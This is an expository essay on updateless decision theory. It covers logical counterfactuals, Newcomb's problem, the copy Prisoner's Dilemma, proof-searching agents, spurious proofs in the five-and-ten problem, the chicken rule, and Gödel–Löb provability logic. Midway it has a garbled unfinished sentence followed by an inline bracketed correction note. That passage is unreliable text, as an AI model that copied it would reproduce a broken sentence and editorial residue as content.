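# Logical causality and modal fixed points in updateless decision theory

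## How can an outcome depend on an action that was never going to be different?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice for agents that are, or can usefully be described as, computer programs. Under UDT, an agent chooses the output of its decision algorithm, or its whole policy, by what follows from that choice wherever the algorithm runs, without first updating on its observations. The programmer Wei Dai proposed UDT on the web forum LessWrong in August 2009. A small group of programmers and mathematicians, several of them connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, then tried to make it precise with provability logic, which studies what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. One of them, Vladimir Slepnev, gave the name *logical causality* to the dependence of an outcome on an action that holds because the agent acts on what its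 action provably implies. A *modal fixed point* is, roughly, the solution of a self-referring definition in provability logic.

Logical causality and modal fixed points both address a difficulty that arises before any question of values or probabilities. A deterministic agent will do exactly one thing, but to choose well it has to compare that thing with alternatives that are, strictly speaking, contradictions.

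### A fixed program in a fixed world

The textbook way to make a decision is to list the available actions, work out what would happen if the agent took each one, and choose the best. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, ask what the second step could mean for a deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, represents such cases with two programs. The *universe program* U takes no input and returns a number, the utility. U contains calls to the *agent program* A, which has access to the source code of both programs and returns an action. If we ignore randomness and outside input for now, A() is a mathematical constant, like the millionth digit of π, and so is U().

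Suppose that A() is 2, and we want to know what U() would have been if A() had been 1. The "if" part is mathematically false, like "7 is even", so no change to the physical facts would make it true. Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible "if" part a *counterpossible*. A *logical counterfactual* is about what would be true if a mathematical fact, such as a program's output, were different. It is a counterpossible whenever its "if" part is false.

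Classical logic doesn't help, because a contradiction implies every statement. This is the principle of explosion. Given both P and not-P, we can infer "P or Q" from P, for any Q, and then infer Q from not-P. So if A() = 2, the implications "A() = 1 → U() = 0" and "A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000" are both true, and so, in Slepnev's example, is the claim that the other action would have made Santa appear. Requiring proofs doesn't solve the problem. Slepnev points out that if the universe is computable, any reasonable formal system also proves the silly implications, because it can verify the run of A step by step, conclude that A() = 2, and derive the rest by explosion. An agent that scored its options by whatever implications were provable could rank them in any order.

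Some counterpossibles seem much more reasonable than others. Soares and Fallenstein use the example of P = NP, the hypothesis that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most people who know the subject would accept that if P = NP, much of the cryptography that protects the Internet would fail. They would presumably still accept this after someone proved that P ≠ NP. But given that proof, "if P = NP, the cryptography is perfectly safe" would follow just as well from pure logic. A decision theory for deterministic agents needs some way to rank the first conditional above the second.

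Conditional probabilities do not obviously supply this dependence. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the expected utility conditional on the agent's taking it, and the probability of an outcome o given an action a is P(o and a) / P(a). With an accurate description of a deterministic agent, P(a) is zero for every action the agent will not take, so the fraction is undefined. One can add some uncertainty by hand, but *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a problem that may then arise. Suppose an agent is almost certain to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays strike its hardware. Conditional on the best action, the hardware is damaged, and the agent would pay a good deal to have itself reset. The expected utility is now defined, but the best action looks bad because of what would have had to go wrong for the agent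 to take it, not because of its effects.

### Two problems in which someone else runs the same program

The usual remedy is causal decision theory, which changes the action and holds fixed everything the action does not physically cause. In the version based on Judea Pearl's work, one draws a graph of causes and effects, cuts the arrows that lead into the agent's action, sets the action to the value under consideration, and traces the effects forward. This method works well for most purposes, but it has problems when another part of the world contains a copy of the agent or a good model of it.

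The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) gives a version in which a predictor who has never yet been wrong presents an agent with two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The predictor has filled the boxes and left before the agent chooses.

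| | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty. If q is the probability that it is full, the causal reasoner expects $1,000,000q from taking one box and $1,000,000q + $1,000 from taking both, so takes both. The evidential reasoner takes one box after observing that people who do so leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both leave with $1,000.

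Now write the problem as a universe program, as Slepnev does, with 1 standing for "take only the opaque box" and 2 for "take both":

```
def U():
    opaque = 1_000_000 if A() == 1 else 0   # the prediction
    clear = 1_000
    if A() == 1:                            # the choice
        return opaque
    return opaque + clear
```

The program calls A twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice, and both calls return the same value because they are the same computation. The program therefore cannot return 0 or 1,001,000, which rules out two cells of the table. Anyone can also see from U alone, without knowing how A works, that A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000 and that A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000.

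These two implications look like the serious ones. A reader of Slepnev's post suggested calling an implication silly if its shortest proof refutes the "if" part or proves the "then" part outright. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this criterion by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. He thought the bigger problem with earlier attempts was the lack of an exact line between silly and serious counterfactuals.

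The other standard case is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic agents who each know that the other is identical. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Let p be the probability that the other agent cooperates. An agent using causal decision theory holds p fixed while varying its own action. Cooperating yields 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p, and defecting yields 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting yields exactly 1 more for every value of p, so the agent defects, its copy does the same, and each gets 1.

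The mistake, if it is one, is holding p fixed. Payoffs of 3 and 0 would require the same program to return two different outputs for the same input, so the only possible payoffs are 2 and 1.

Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that many decision theorists, including David Lewis, think it rational to defect even against a perfect copy, because an agent does better by defecting whatever the copy does. Their own case for cooperation depends on whether the question is asked before or after the copying. Someone who could reprogram only one of the two agents after the copying should make it defect, but someone writing the algorithm that both agents will run should make it cooperate. A causal decision theorist can accept both points. A causal agent that can rewrite itself before the copying will make itself cooperate, because the rewrite physically causes both copies to cooperate and the payoff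 is 2 instead of 1. After the copying, the same agent will decline the same rewrite, even though its preferences and the game are unchanged.

This seems to me-free observers of the debate a strong consideration, though

[Correction: please delete the unfinished sentence directly above, which I garbled. The paragraph should read as follows.]

That reversal counts heavily against the causal rule, though it does not refute it. Yudkowsky reports that causal theorists have a reply for Newcomb's problem, which is that the predictor has decided to reward irrational people, as an eccentric might pay people to believe that the sky is green. The reply is harder to make about the copy dilemma, where the payoffs depend only on the two actions and not on how anyone reasons. The argument also works without a perfect copy. Against an opponent who takes the same action as the agent nine times in ten, cooperating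 yields 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, and defecting yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

### Choosing the output of an algorithm

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks what follows if an agent's decision algorithm S returns Y rather than Z on input X, where X is all the agent's memories and sensory data. The most immediate consequence is that every program that calls S on X receives Y. So does any program that instead calls a logically equivalent subroutine, S′. If another subroutine returns only the first bit of S's output, the choice determines that bit. Dai then treats the physical universe as a program that contains S. The agent looks for all the places where its output makes a difference and picks the output that makes the whole program run best by its own preferences.

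Yudkowsky arrived at much the same idea, that the agent should choose as though it were fixing the output of an abstract computation that both its own brain and the predictor's model of it carry out. Functional decision theory, a later relative, keeps this idea. In the copy dilemma, both agents do whatever the algorithm returns. Each gets 2 if it returns "cooperate" and 1 if it returns "defect", so it returns "cooperate". In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box.

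Yudkowsky acknowledges that the timeless reasoner still imagines impossible worlds, since every decision it considers, except one, belongs to a logically inconsistent world. In his view, the causal reasoner imagines a world that it could already recognise as impossible, in which one computation gives two results, while the timeless reasoner does not yet know which of its imagined worlds are impossible, because it has not finished deciding. That explains how deliberation can start, but it does not define what follows from an output that the algorithm will never return. Dai left this job to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and listed the handling of mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. The approach that leads to modal fixed points replaces this subroutine with proof, so the agent looks for an action that provably implies a good outcome.

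The word "updateless" refers to a separate part of the theory. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation. An updateless agent picks the best policy before taking its observations into account, then follows that policy whatever it observes. In Dai's example, known as counterfactual mugging, an agent with $100 faces a coin toss. On heads, someone asks it for the $100. On tails, it receives $10,000 if a predictor expects that it would have paid on heads. With an accurate predictor, the policy of paying is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 10,100 = $5,050 and the policy of refusing is worth $100, so the updateless agent pays even after it has seen heads. The program A in the Newcomb code has no input, so its policy is a single action and this part of the theory makes no difference there.

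### Proofs about programs

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms describe zero, the "add one" operation, addition and multiplication, and include the principle of induction. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check whether a list is a proof.

A theory of numbers such as PA can make statements about programs because programs, and the records of their runs, can be encoded as numbers. "A() = 1" is then shorthand for a long sentence of arithmetic. Whenever a program halts with a certain output, PA proves that it does, since the finite record of the run is enough evidence. But some programs run forever without PA proving that they do.

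So truth and provability are different. A theory is *sound* if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers, and *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory may still prove falsehoods. The arguments about these agents generally assume that PA is sound.

The agent also needs to reason about itself, and it may seem that no program could contain its own complete source code, since the code would have to contain a copy of the code, and so on without end. The trick that avoids the regress bears the name *quining*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Consider this instruction:

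> Print the next words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the next words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys the instruction prints exactly that instruction, quotation included. One part of the text serves as a command and another as data, and the command rebuilds the whole text from the data. A program can do the same, and once it has its own source code in memory, it can use that code for anything, including constructing sentences about its own output. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that this is always possible. Its counterpart for sentences is the diagonal lemma: for any property C that PA can express, there is a sentence B such that PA proves "B if and only if the code number of B has property C".

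One such property is provability itself. Write □X for the sentence of arithmetic which states that some number encodes a PA proof of X. Critch, in *Löb's Lemma*, is careful to separate □X from the remark "PA proves X". The remark is ours, about PA from outside; □X is a formula in PA's own language, and PA may or may not prove it. Three rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* attributes to the logician Martin Löb, govern the box:

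1. If PA proves X, then PA proves □X.
2. PA proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y).
3. PA proves □X → □□X.

There is no fourth rule that PA proves □X → X, "if X is provable, then X", for every X. Every instance is true if PA is sound, but PA can't prove them all unless it is inconsistent. Let ⊥ be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Then □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can prove that only if PA is inconsistent. The theorem also gives an example of a theory that is consistent but unsound. If PA is consistent, adding the false axiom □⊥ to it produces no contradiction, because otherwise PA would prove ¬□⊥.

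By Löb's theorem, **if PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X.** To prove this, assume that PA proves □X → X. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence B for which PA proves B ↔ (□B → X). Using the three rules, we can then show that PA proves each of the following:

1. □B → □(□B → X), from the definition of B by rules 1 and 2.
2. □B → (□□B → □X), from step 1 by rule 2.
3. □B → □X, from step 2, because rule 3 supplies □□B.
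4. □B → X, from step 3 and the assumption.
5. B, because step 4 is just what B is equivalent to.
6. □B, from step 5 by rule 1.
7. X, from steps 4 and 6.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which X is ⊥. Leon Henkin prompted Löb's work in 1952 by asking what one can infer about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, so that PA proves H ↔ □H. Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own *un*provability, is true and unprovable. H is provable, because PA proves □H → H and Löb's theorem then gives H. The equivalence alone seems to allow either case, since H would be true if provable and false if unprovable.

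The same thing can happen to a program. Program A checks the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on for one that encodes a PA proof of "A() = 1", and returns 1 as soon as it finds one. The search does end, though this isn't obvious from the program. PA proves that if there is a proof of "A() = 1", then A finds it and returns 1, or in symbols, □(A() = 1) → A() = 1. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves A() = 1, so A finds the proof and returns 1. Suppose the program instead returned 2 when it found a proof of "A() = 1". If it ever found one, PA would also prove A() = 2, and therefore a contradiction, so if PA is consistent, this version never halts.

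## How can an agent choose by searching for proofs about itself?

A program that searches for a proof of "A() = 1", and returns 1 when it finds one, will return 1 whether that is a good action or a terrible one. To make the program choose, we can have it look for sentences that connect its actions to outcomes, such as "A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000". Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, described an agent of this kind, building on ideas of Dai, Yudkowsky and Vladimir Nesov, another member of the group. The agent does the following:

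1. Go through all proofs up to some fixed length, and keep every one that ends in a sentence of the form A() = a → U() = u, for any action a and utility u.
2. Find the largest u among these sentences and return the a that goes with it.

In Newcomb's problem, both implications we can read off U have short proofs. The agent finds these proofs, compares $1,000,000 with $1,000, and takes one box. The one-line program "return 1" would do equally well here, but the proof-searching agent contains nothing about Newcomb's problem. Slepnev wanted an agent that would work in a variety of universes without knowing about any of them in advance.

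He found the reason it works so strange that he advised people to read it more than once. Almost all of the agent's implications have a false "if" part, the exception being the one it acts on. By returning a, the agent makes A() = a true. Since PA proves only truths, U() = u is also true, so the agent gets the utility for which it picked the action.

The principle of explosion might still let PA prove arbitrary implications about actions the agent doesn't take. Suppose the agent returns x, and PA proves two different utilities for some other action y. U() can't have two values, so PA proves A() ≠ y, and therefore proves that A() = y implies any utility, including one larger than the utility it proves for x. The agent picks the action with the largest provable utility, so it would have returned y, and PA would have proved the false statement A() ≠ y. So each untaken action has only one provable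 utility, as long as the limit on proof length leaves room for the few extra steps.

Slepnev's agent can't use its finding that one box pays more to argue itself into taking two. The argument would be that it will therefore never take two boxes, that taking two therefore implies any utility you like, and that it should therefore take two. The LessWrong wiki's entry *5-and-10* records an argument of this form as the "heavy ghost problem". The first step fails because, to prove that it won't take two boxes, the agent has to prove that it will find no better implication about taking two. It can infer that only by assuming that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. PA does eventually prove A() = 1 by checking the record of the finished run, but that proof is longer than any the agent examined.

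### An agent that doesn't know where it is

*Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) describes an ordinary control problem as one with an explicit variable that the controller can set, but U has no such variable.

A comment on Slepnev's 2010 post describes a version of the Newcomb program that, unlike the original, doesn't call A by name. The universe runs agent1() to make the prediction and agent2() to make the choice, while the agent knows its own code as agent3(). If PA proves that the three programs return the same value, it also proves that agent3() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000, and the agent takes one box as before. Soares and Fallenstein consider it an advantage of the method that the agent doesn't need a list of its copies, since any proof of what follows from its output already identifies every place it occurs.

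U can be rewritten as a function U′ of the agent's action in many ways, so the agent can't just pick any rewrite, feed in each action in turn, and compare the results. Slepnev pointed this out to a reader who suggested this simpler method. One rewrite ignores its argument and repeats the code of U. Another might replace one copy of the agent but miss a second, slightly edited copy, and an agent that relied on it could defect against a program equivalent to itself. Choosing the right rewrite requires finding everything in the universe that depends on the agent's output, which is the problem we started with.

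The proof-searching agent has a different limitation. It can take account of a copy of itself only if the proof system can prove that it is a copy.

### The five-and-ten problem

The length limit in the 2010 algorithm is an arbitrary number that has nothing to do with U. It seems natural to drop it and let the agent search until it has one implication for each action, then act on those. This agent can go badly wrong in a universe that could hardly be easier:

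```
def U():
    if A() == 5:
        return 5
    return 10
```

The agent may take $5 or $10, and it prefers more money. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how it can still end up with $5. To keep the search simple, he gives the agent a *halting oracle*, an imagined device that determines whether any given program halts. The agent can check whether X is provable by using the oracle on a program that looks for a proof of X and stops when it finds one.

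For each action, the agent goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order and keeps the first u for which PA proves A() = a → U() = u. It then takes the action with the largest u. Suppose that it tries 5 first for the action of taking $5, and 0 first for the action of taking $10. PA then proves each of the following:

1. A() = 5 → U() = 5, from the code of U.
2. The agent keeps 5 as the utility of taking $5, because PA proves □(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and 5 is the first utility that the agent tries for this action.
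3. □(A() = 5) → □(A() ≠ 10), because the agent returns only one action.
4. □(A() = 5) → □(A() = 10 → U() = 0), from line 3, because a false "if" part implies anything.
5. If □(A() = 5), the agent keeps 0 as the utility of taking $10, because 0 is the first utility that it tries for this action.
6. □(A() = 5) → A() = 5, from lines 2 and 5, because 5 is more than 0.
7. A() = 5, from line 6 by Löb's theorem.

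PA is sound, so the agent does take $5, and it makes no logical error in doing so. The sentence "if I take $10, I get 0" is true because its "if" part is false, which is in turn because the agent acted on the sentence. An implication like this, provable only because the agent provably doesn't take the action, is a *spurious counterfactual*. The genuine counterfactual, A() = 10 → U() = 10, is also provable, but the agent stopped searching before it found a proof.

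Lines 2 and 5 use facts about the order of the search. An agent that didn't know its own search order could not infer "this is the proof I will act on" from "a proof exists". Benson-Tilsen points out that the argument can't always work, because a matching argument would then prove that the agent takes $10, and PA would be inconsistent. Here, the matching argument fails at line 2. PA can't prove that the agent keeps 10 as the utility of taking $10, because the agent tries 0 first. PA would have to prove that the implication with 0 has no proof, which would require proving its own consistency.

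The problem also arises without oracles. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Benja Fallenstein with first raising it and constructs an ordinary program that has it. Action 1 pays 5, and anything else pays 10. The agent receives a proof from another program, Q, and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Let X be the sentence "if the agent returns 1, it gets 5, and if it returns anything else, it gets at most 5". Let Q search through all proofs for a proof of X and give it to the agent if it finds one. If X is provable, Q finds the proof, and the agent returns 1 and gets 5. Both halves of X are then true, the second because its "if" part is false, even though other actions pay 10. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q therefore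 finds a valid proof of X, and the agent takes the worse action.

Slepnev worries that a programmer could build something like Q by accident, even though Q looks like sabotage. Suppose U performs a long computation before it returns the 10. The genuine proof that the other action is better has to follow that computation, while the spurious proof for action 1 can ignore it and may be much shorter. A search that begins with the actions likely to have short proofs will tend to find the spurious proof first. If the long computation ends in 0 instead of 10, an agent using the same search may take the right action for the wrong reason.

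This is a problem for the "mathematical intuition subroutine" that Dai had left to evaluate actions. Such a subroutine can mislead an agent even if it never asserts a falsehood, because the agent's choice helps determine which sentences are true. A comment on the 2010 post describes a universe that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and a subroutine that assigns 99% probability to "action 1 implies 1" and to "action 2 implies 5". An agent that relies on this subroutine takes action 2, and both sentences turn out to be true.

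Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traces the problem to the comparison between actions. A *satisficer* acts as soon as it has proved that some action achieves a fixed goal, for example a utility of at least 7. It is safe because it uses only the implication whose "if" part it makes true. A maximiser also uses implications about the actions it rejects, and these can be spurious. Fallenstein adds that an agent that doesn't maximise can still be in danger. It might take a fallback action unless it can prove that a particular alternative yields more. If the fallback is to take $10, a spurious proof that this yields 1 will lead the agent to take $5, which makes the proof's conclusion true.

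### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov's repair is to make spurious proofs impossible by threatening to falsify them. Before it does anything else, the agent checks whether there is a proof that it won't take some action, and if there is, it takes that action. By his own account, in the discussion under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, he had the rule by about April 2011, in the form "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". In December 2011, he saw that it gave a much neater result for an agent with an oracle. Slepnev published the combined algorithm that month:

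1. If PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a utility u such that PA proves A() = a → U() = u. If some action has no such u, "break down and cry".
3. Return the action with the largest u.

Step 1 is the *chicken rule*. If PA is sound, the agent never uses it, because using it would mean PA had proved a falsehood. The rule still affects what PA can prove. In the five-and-ten problem, the derivation no longer reaches line 6. If PA proved that the agent takes $5, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take $10, and the chicken rule would make the agent take $10.

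Slepnev shows that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem by way of two lemmas.

*Lemma 1.* PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and A() = 2 → U() = 1,000, the two implications that we read off the code of U.

*Lemma 2.* PA proves no other utility for either action. Suppose, for example, that PA proved A() = 1 → U() = 42. By Lemma 1, PA would then also prove A() ≠ 1. The chicken rule would make the agent return 1, so PA would have proved a false statement. The same argument works for action 2.

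So in step 2 the agent finds exactly the two genuine implications, and in step 3 it returns 1. PA can't prove that it returns 1. If PA proved A() = 1, it would also prove A() ≠ 2, and the agent would return 2. We prove the lemmas from outside PA by assuming that PA is sound, and a stronger theory such as standard set theory can carry out this reasoning. As Slepnev describes it, the universe is still deterministic, but the oracle makes that determinism inaccessible to the agent's formal system.

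In the first version of the post, Slepnev wrote that using the chicken rule would make the formal system inconsistent. A reader called Misha corrected this to "unsound". Let a be the first action that the agent checks in step 1. If PA proves A() ≠ a, it also proves that the agent will find this proof and return a, so PA is inconsistent. Now let b be the second action, and suppose that PA proves A() ≠ b. PA also proves that the agent will return b unless the check on a has already succeeded. PA therefore proves that the check on a did succeed, and so that PA is inconsistent. A consistent theory can falsely prove its own inconsistency, as PA does when we add the false axiom □⊥, but a sound theory can't.

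Slepnev intended the universes in which the agent never breaks down to roughly match the "fair" decision problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's action. He admitted he had no strong argument that they do. A universe that rewards agents for having particular source code is unfair in this sense, and for any decision theory, one can build such a universe to punish it.

Several readers proposed ways to do without the chicken rule. One was to ignore any action the agent provably won't take and choose the best of the rest. But then, if the formal system proves that the agent takes $5, the agent takes $5 for that reason alone. According to one reply, this agent is asking what the laws of nature imply it will do, when it should be asking what to do. Another proposal was to suppose that each run of the agent has a tiny chance of going wrong and returning a random action, so that no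 action has probability zero. Slepnev objected that the errors would have to be the same in every copy. Newcomb's problem shows why. Suppose the agent normally takes both boxes, and only the run that makes the choice goes wrong. The agent then takes only the opaque box after the predictor has left it empty, so one-boxing appears to pay nothing.

### Searching from the best outcome down

The chicken rule blocks spurious proofs with a separate step. Soares and Fallenstein get much the same protection from the order of the search alone. Their agent has a finite list of outcomes, sorted from best to worst, and a finite list of actions:

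```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "A() = a → U() = o":
            return a
return the first action on the list
```

The agent needs an oracle to know when a sentence has no proof. Soares and Fallenstein think this is forgivable because they intend the algorithm to define what it means to choose the best action, not to be run. The algorithm's last line gives a *default action* to take if the agent finds no proof at all.

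The agent is in effect a satisficer that starts with the highest possible goal and lowers it one step at a time. It acts on a single implication, and doing so makes the "if" part true. A spurious implication can therefore only make an action look better than it is, never worse. The agent would then be inclined to take that action, but a spurious implication holds only because its "if" part is false, and taking the action would make that part true.

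More exactly, **either the agent gets the best outcome on the list, or there is no action that PA proves it won't take.** To see this, suppose that PA does prove A() ≠ a for some action a. Then PA proves that A() = a implies the best outcome, because it implies everything. The search therefore ends in the first round, with one of two results:

- The agent returns a. But PA proved A() ≠ a, so PA has proved a falsehood, which is impossible if it is sound.
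- The agent returns another action b, because PA proves that A() = b implies the best outcome. Since A() = b is now true, the agent really gets the best outcome.

If instead there is no action that PA proves the agent won't take, then PA proves at most one outcome for each action, and the implications the agent finds are genuine. Soares and Fallenstein derive the guarantee from the consistency of PA. As with the chicken rule, consistency is enough only for the first action the agent checks, and the general case requires PA to be sound.

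The first half of the guarantee covers cases in which the agent can prove what it will do without being harmed by the proof. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the only listed outcomes are $1,000,000 and $1,000, and the agent checks one-boxing first. PA proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. It also proves that this is provable, and therefore that the agent will stop at its first question. So PA proves A() = 1 and A() ≠ 2. Under the chicken rule, a proof of A() ≠ 2 would be ruinous. Here, it only lets PA prove arbitrary claims about what would follow from two-boxing, and these don't affect the choice because the agent stops before considering them.

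In the copy dilemma, the search takes more than one round. The outcomes, from best to worst, are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the agent checks cooperation before defection. Since both players run the same algorithm, PA proves that A() = C implies outcome 2 and that A() = D implies outcome 1.

In the first round, the agent looks for a proof that cooperating yields 3. There is none, but Soares and Fallenstein warn that showing this takes care. The fact that a cooperator can't get 3 isn't enough, because PA can prove any implication whose "if" part it can refute. If PA proved "A() = C implies 3", it could combine this with "A() = C implies 2" to prove A() ≠ C. But the agent would respond to the first proof by returning C, so PA would have proved a falsehood. The agent next looks for a proof that defecting yields 3, which the same argument rules out. In the second round, it finds a proof that cooperating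 yields 2, so it cooperates, its copy does the same, and each gets 2.

Benson-Tilsen determines whether any other search order would work in a class of simple universes, where the utility depends only on the action and PA can prove each action's true utility. His agent, as before, keeps the first utility it can prove for each action and then compares these utilities. He first shows that only two numbers per action matter, the first utility the agent tries and the true one. If the agent finds a false utility for an action, PA must prove that the agent doesn't take that action. PA then also proves the first utility on the list, so the agent keeps that one.

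He then works out which action the agent takes. Action k *dominates* action i if both the true utility of k and the first utility tried for k are larger than the first utility tried for i. The agent never takes an action that some worse action dominates. In the five-and-ten example, the true utility of taking $5 and the first utility tried for it are both 5, and the first utility tried for taking $10 is 0. So taking $5 dominates taking $10, and the agent takes $5.

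Trying 10 first only in the search for taking $5 doesn't help, because 5 and 10 are both still larger than 0. If both searches start at 10, however, the true utility of taking $5 doesn't exceed 10, the domination disappears, and the agent takes $10. Benson-Tilsen concludes that starting every search from the top is the only order that guarantees the best result whatever the true utilities are. He regards this as a form of playing chicken. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take some action, the agent would assign that action the highest possible utility, and would then take it or another action with the same assigned utility.

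The guarantee applies only when the agent analyses its own algorithm, and the same procedure can misjudge some other program. It is also of little use when the relevant proofs don't exist. Soares and Fallenstein give the examples of environments with real randomness and environments in which other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

### Objections to the chicken rule

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying even though his own theorem supports it. An agent that follows it seems to sabotage its self-knowledge on purpose. He replies that an agent that knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs may have no alternative, and he calls the theorem "some small evidence" for this. That seems about right, since the theorem covers only agents that search in a simple, known order. He also says it's unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the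 rule, and that the rule doesn't carry over easily to agents that use probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to immediately take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, this may only raise the action's probability to something infinitesimal.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that contradictions can arise from events correlated with the action. For example, an agent might always picture the number it is about to choose, and never picture a number at any other time. From scans of its brain, we might prove that it will picture 5 without first proving that it will choose 5. We could also prove that if it chooses 10, it will picture 10. If we then suppose that it chooses 10, it must picture both numbers and also only one, and from this contradiction we can derive any utility. A perfect predictor could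 cause the same problem. The post claims that the chicken rule doesn't help, because the agent never proves anything directly about its choice.

This objection doesn't work as stated against the 2011 algorithm. If the formal system proves that the agent will picture only 5, and that choosing 10 would mean picturing 10, then it also proves that the agent won't choose 10. The oracle detects that such a proof exists, however roundabout, and the agent then chooses 10. The objection does work against an agent that looks only for short or direct proofs about its choice, as any agent without an oracle must.

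A more damaging objection concerns the order in which the agent checks its actions in step 1. For a single agent in a problem like Newcomb's, the order makes no difference. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before, two agents can both follow the 2011 algorithm but check their actions in different orders. Agent A first checks whether PA proves that it won't defect, while agent A′ first checks whether PA proves that it won't cooperate.

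If we add to PA the false axiom that PA proves everything (□⊥), it follows that both agents use the chicken rule on the first action they check. So A defects and gets 3, while A′ cooperates and gets 0. The enlarged theory is consistent and contains everything that PA proves. Therefore, if PA proves that defecting gives A a particular utility, that utility must be 3, and if PA proves that cooperating gives A′ a particular utility, it must be 0.

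A′ will therefore never cooperate, because defecting always gives it at least 1. If A completed its search, it would have found 3 for defecting and at most 2 for cooperating, so it would defect. Since PA is sound, it would then actually get 3, which requires A′ to cooperate. A′ never does, so A can't complete its search, and it breaks down. A seemingly minor programming difference has thus prevented two near-copies from cooperating. Having each agent run through all the theorems of PA and act on the first one of the form A() ≠ a doesn't help, because two agents may run through the theorems in different orders. Slepnev had claimed only that his result extends to identical agents, and said in the discussion under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* that he had no good solution for other cases.

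The most general complaint is that the chicken rule prevents one kind of contradiction but leaves the idea of a counterfactual undefined. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* calls it a hack for this reason. A commenter on the 2011 post was at first more hopeful, because the rule guarantees that for each action a, the formal system remains consistent when we assume A() = a, and so gives a consistent theory of what would follow from every action. The commenter then had second thoughts, because we could get the same result more easily by replacing A, everywhere in the universe, with an equivalent program that the formal system can't analyse. But that would require finding every place where the universe depends on A, and if we can do that, "we've already solved the problem!"

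## What is a modal fixed point, and how does it tie an outcome to an action?

Every agent so far has needed its own argument about which proofs exist, and these arguments are easy to get wrong. Provability logic replaces many of them with a calculation. We keep only the sentences the agent's program tests for provability and how its action depends on the results. The action is then the solution of an equation in which the action appears, and a theorem from the 1970s guarantees that the equation has exactly one solution.

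### The logic of provability

*Gödel–Löb logic* (GL) is ordinary propositional logic with a box added. Its formulas consist of variables such as p and q, the constants ⊤ ("true") and ⊥ ("false"), the usual connectives, and □. It has no numbers or quantifiers, so it can express "if p is provable, then q is not" but not how long a proof is.

GL has three kinds of axiom:

1. every propositional tautology, including those with boxed parts, such as □p ∨ ¬□p
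2. □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y)
3. □(□X → X) → □X

GL also has two inference rules. The first lets us infer Y from X and X → Y. The second lets us infer □X from X, but only when X is a theorem. GL doesn't prove p → □p, because a sentence can be true without being provable.

Axiom 3 is Löb's theorem formalized in the theory. PA can carry out the proof of Löb's theorem, so it proves every instance of this axiom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the axiom first appeared as a modal principle in a 1963 paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which didn't cover arithmetic.

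Löb's other rule for PA, □X → □□X, isn't on the list because it follows from the rest. Let Y stand for X ∧ □X. Then X implies □Y → Y, because □Y implies □X, and X and □X together give Y. GL proves this, so it also proves □X → □(□Y → Y). By axiom 3, □(□Y → Y) implies □Y, and □Y implies □□X.

We translate a formula of GL into arithmetic by replacing each variable with a sentence of arithmetic and reading the box as "PA proves". Every theorem of GL then becomes a theorem of PA, whichever sentences we choose. In 1976, Robert Solovay proved the much harder converse: **if every such translation of a formula is a theorem of PA, then GL proves the formula.** So GL captures everything that PA can prove about its own provability in this restricted language. For example, GL doesn't prove □p ∨ □¬p. By Solovay's theorem, PA doesn't prove the translation for some sentence of arithmetic, and PA can neither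 prove nor refute that sentence.

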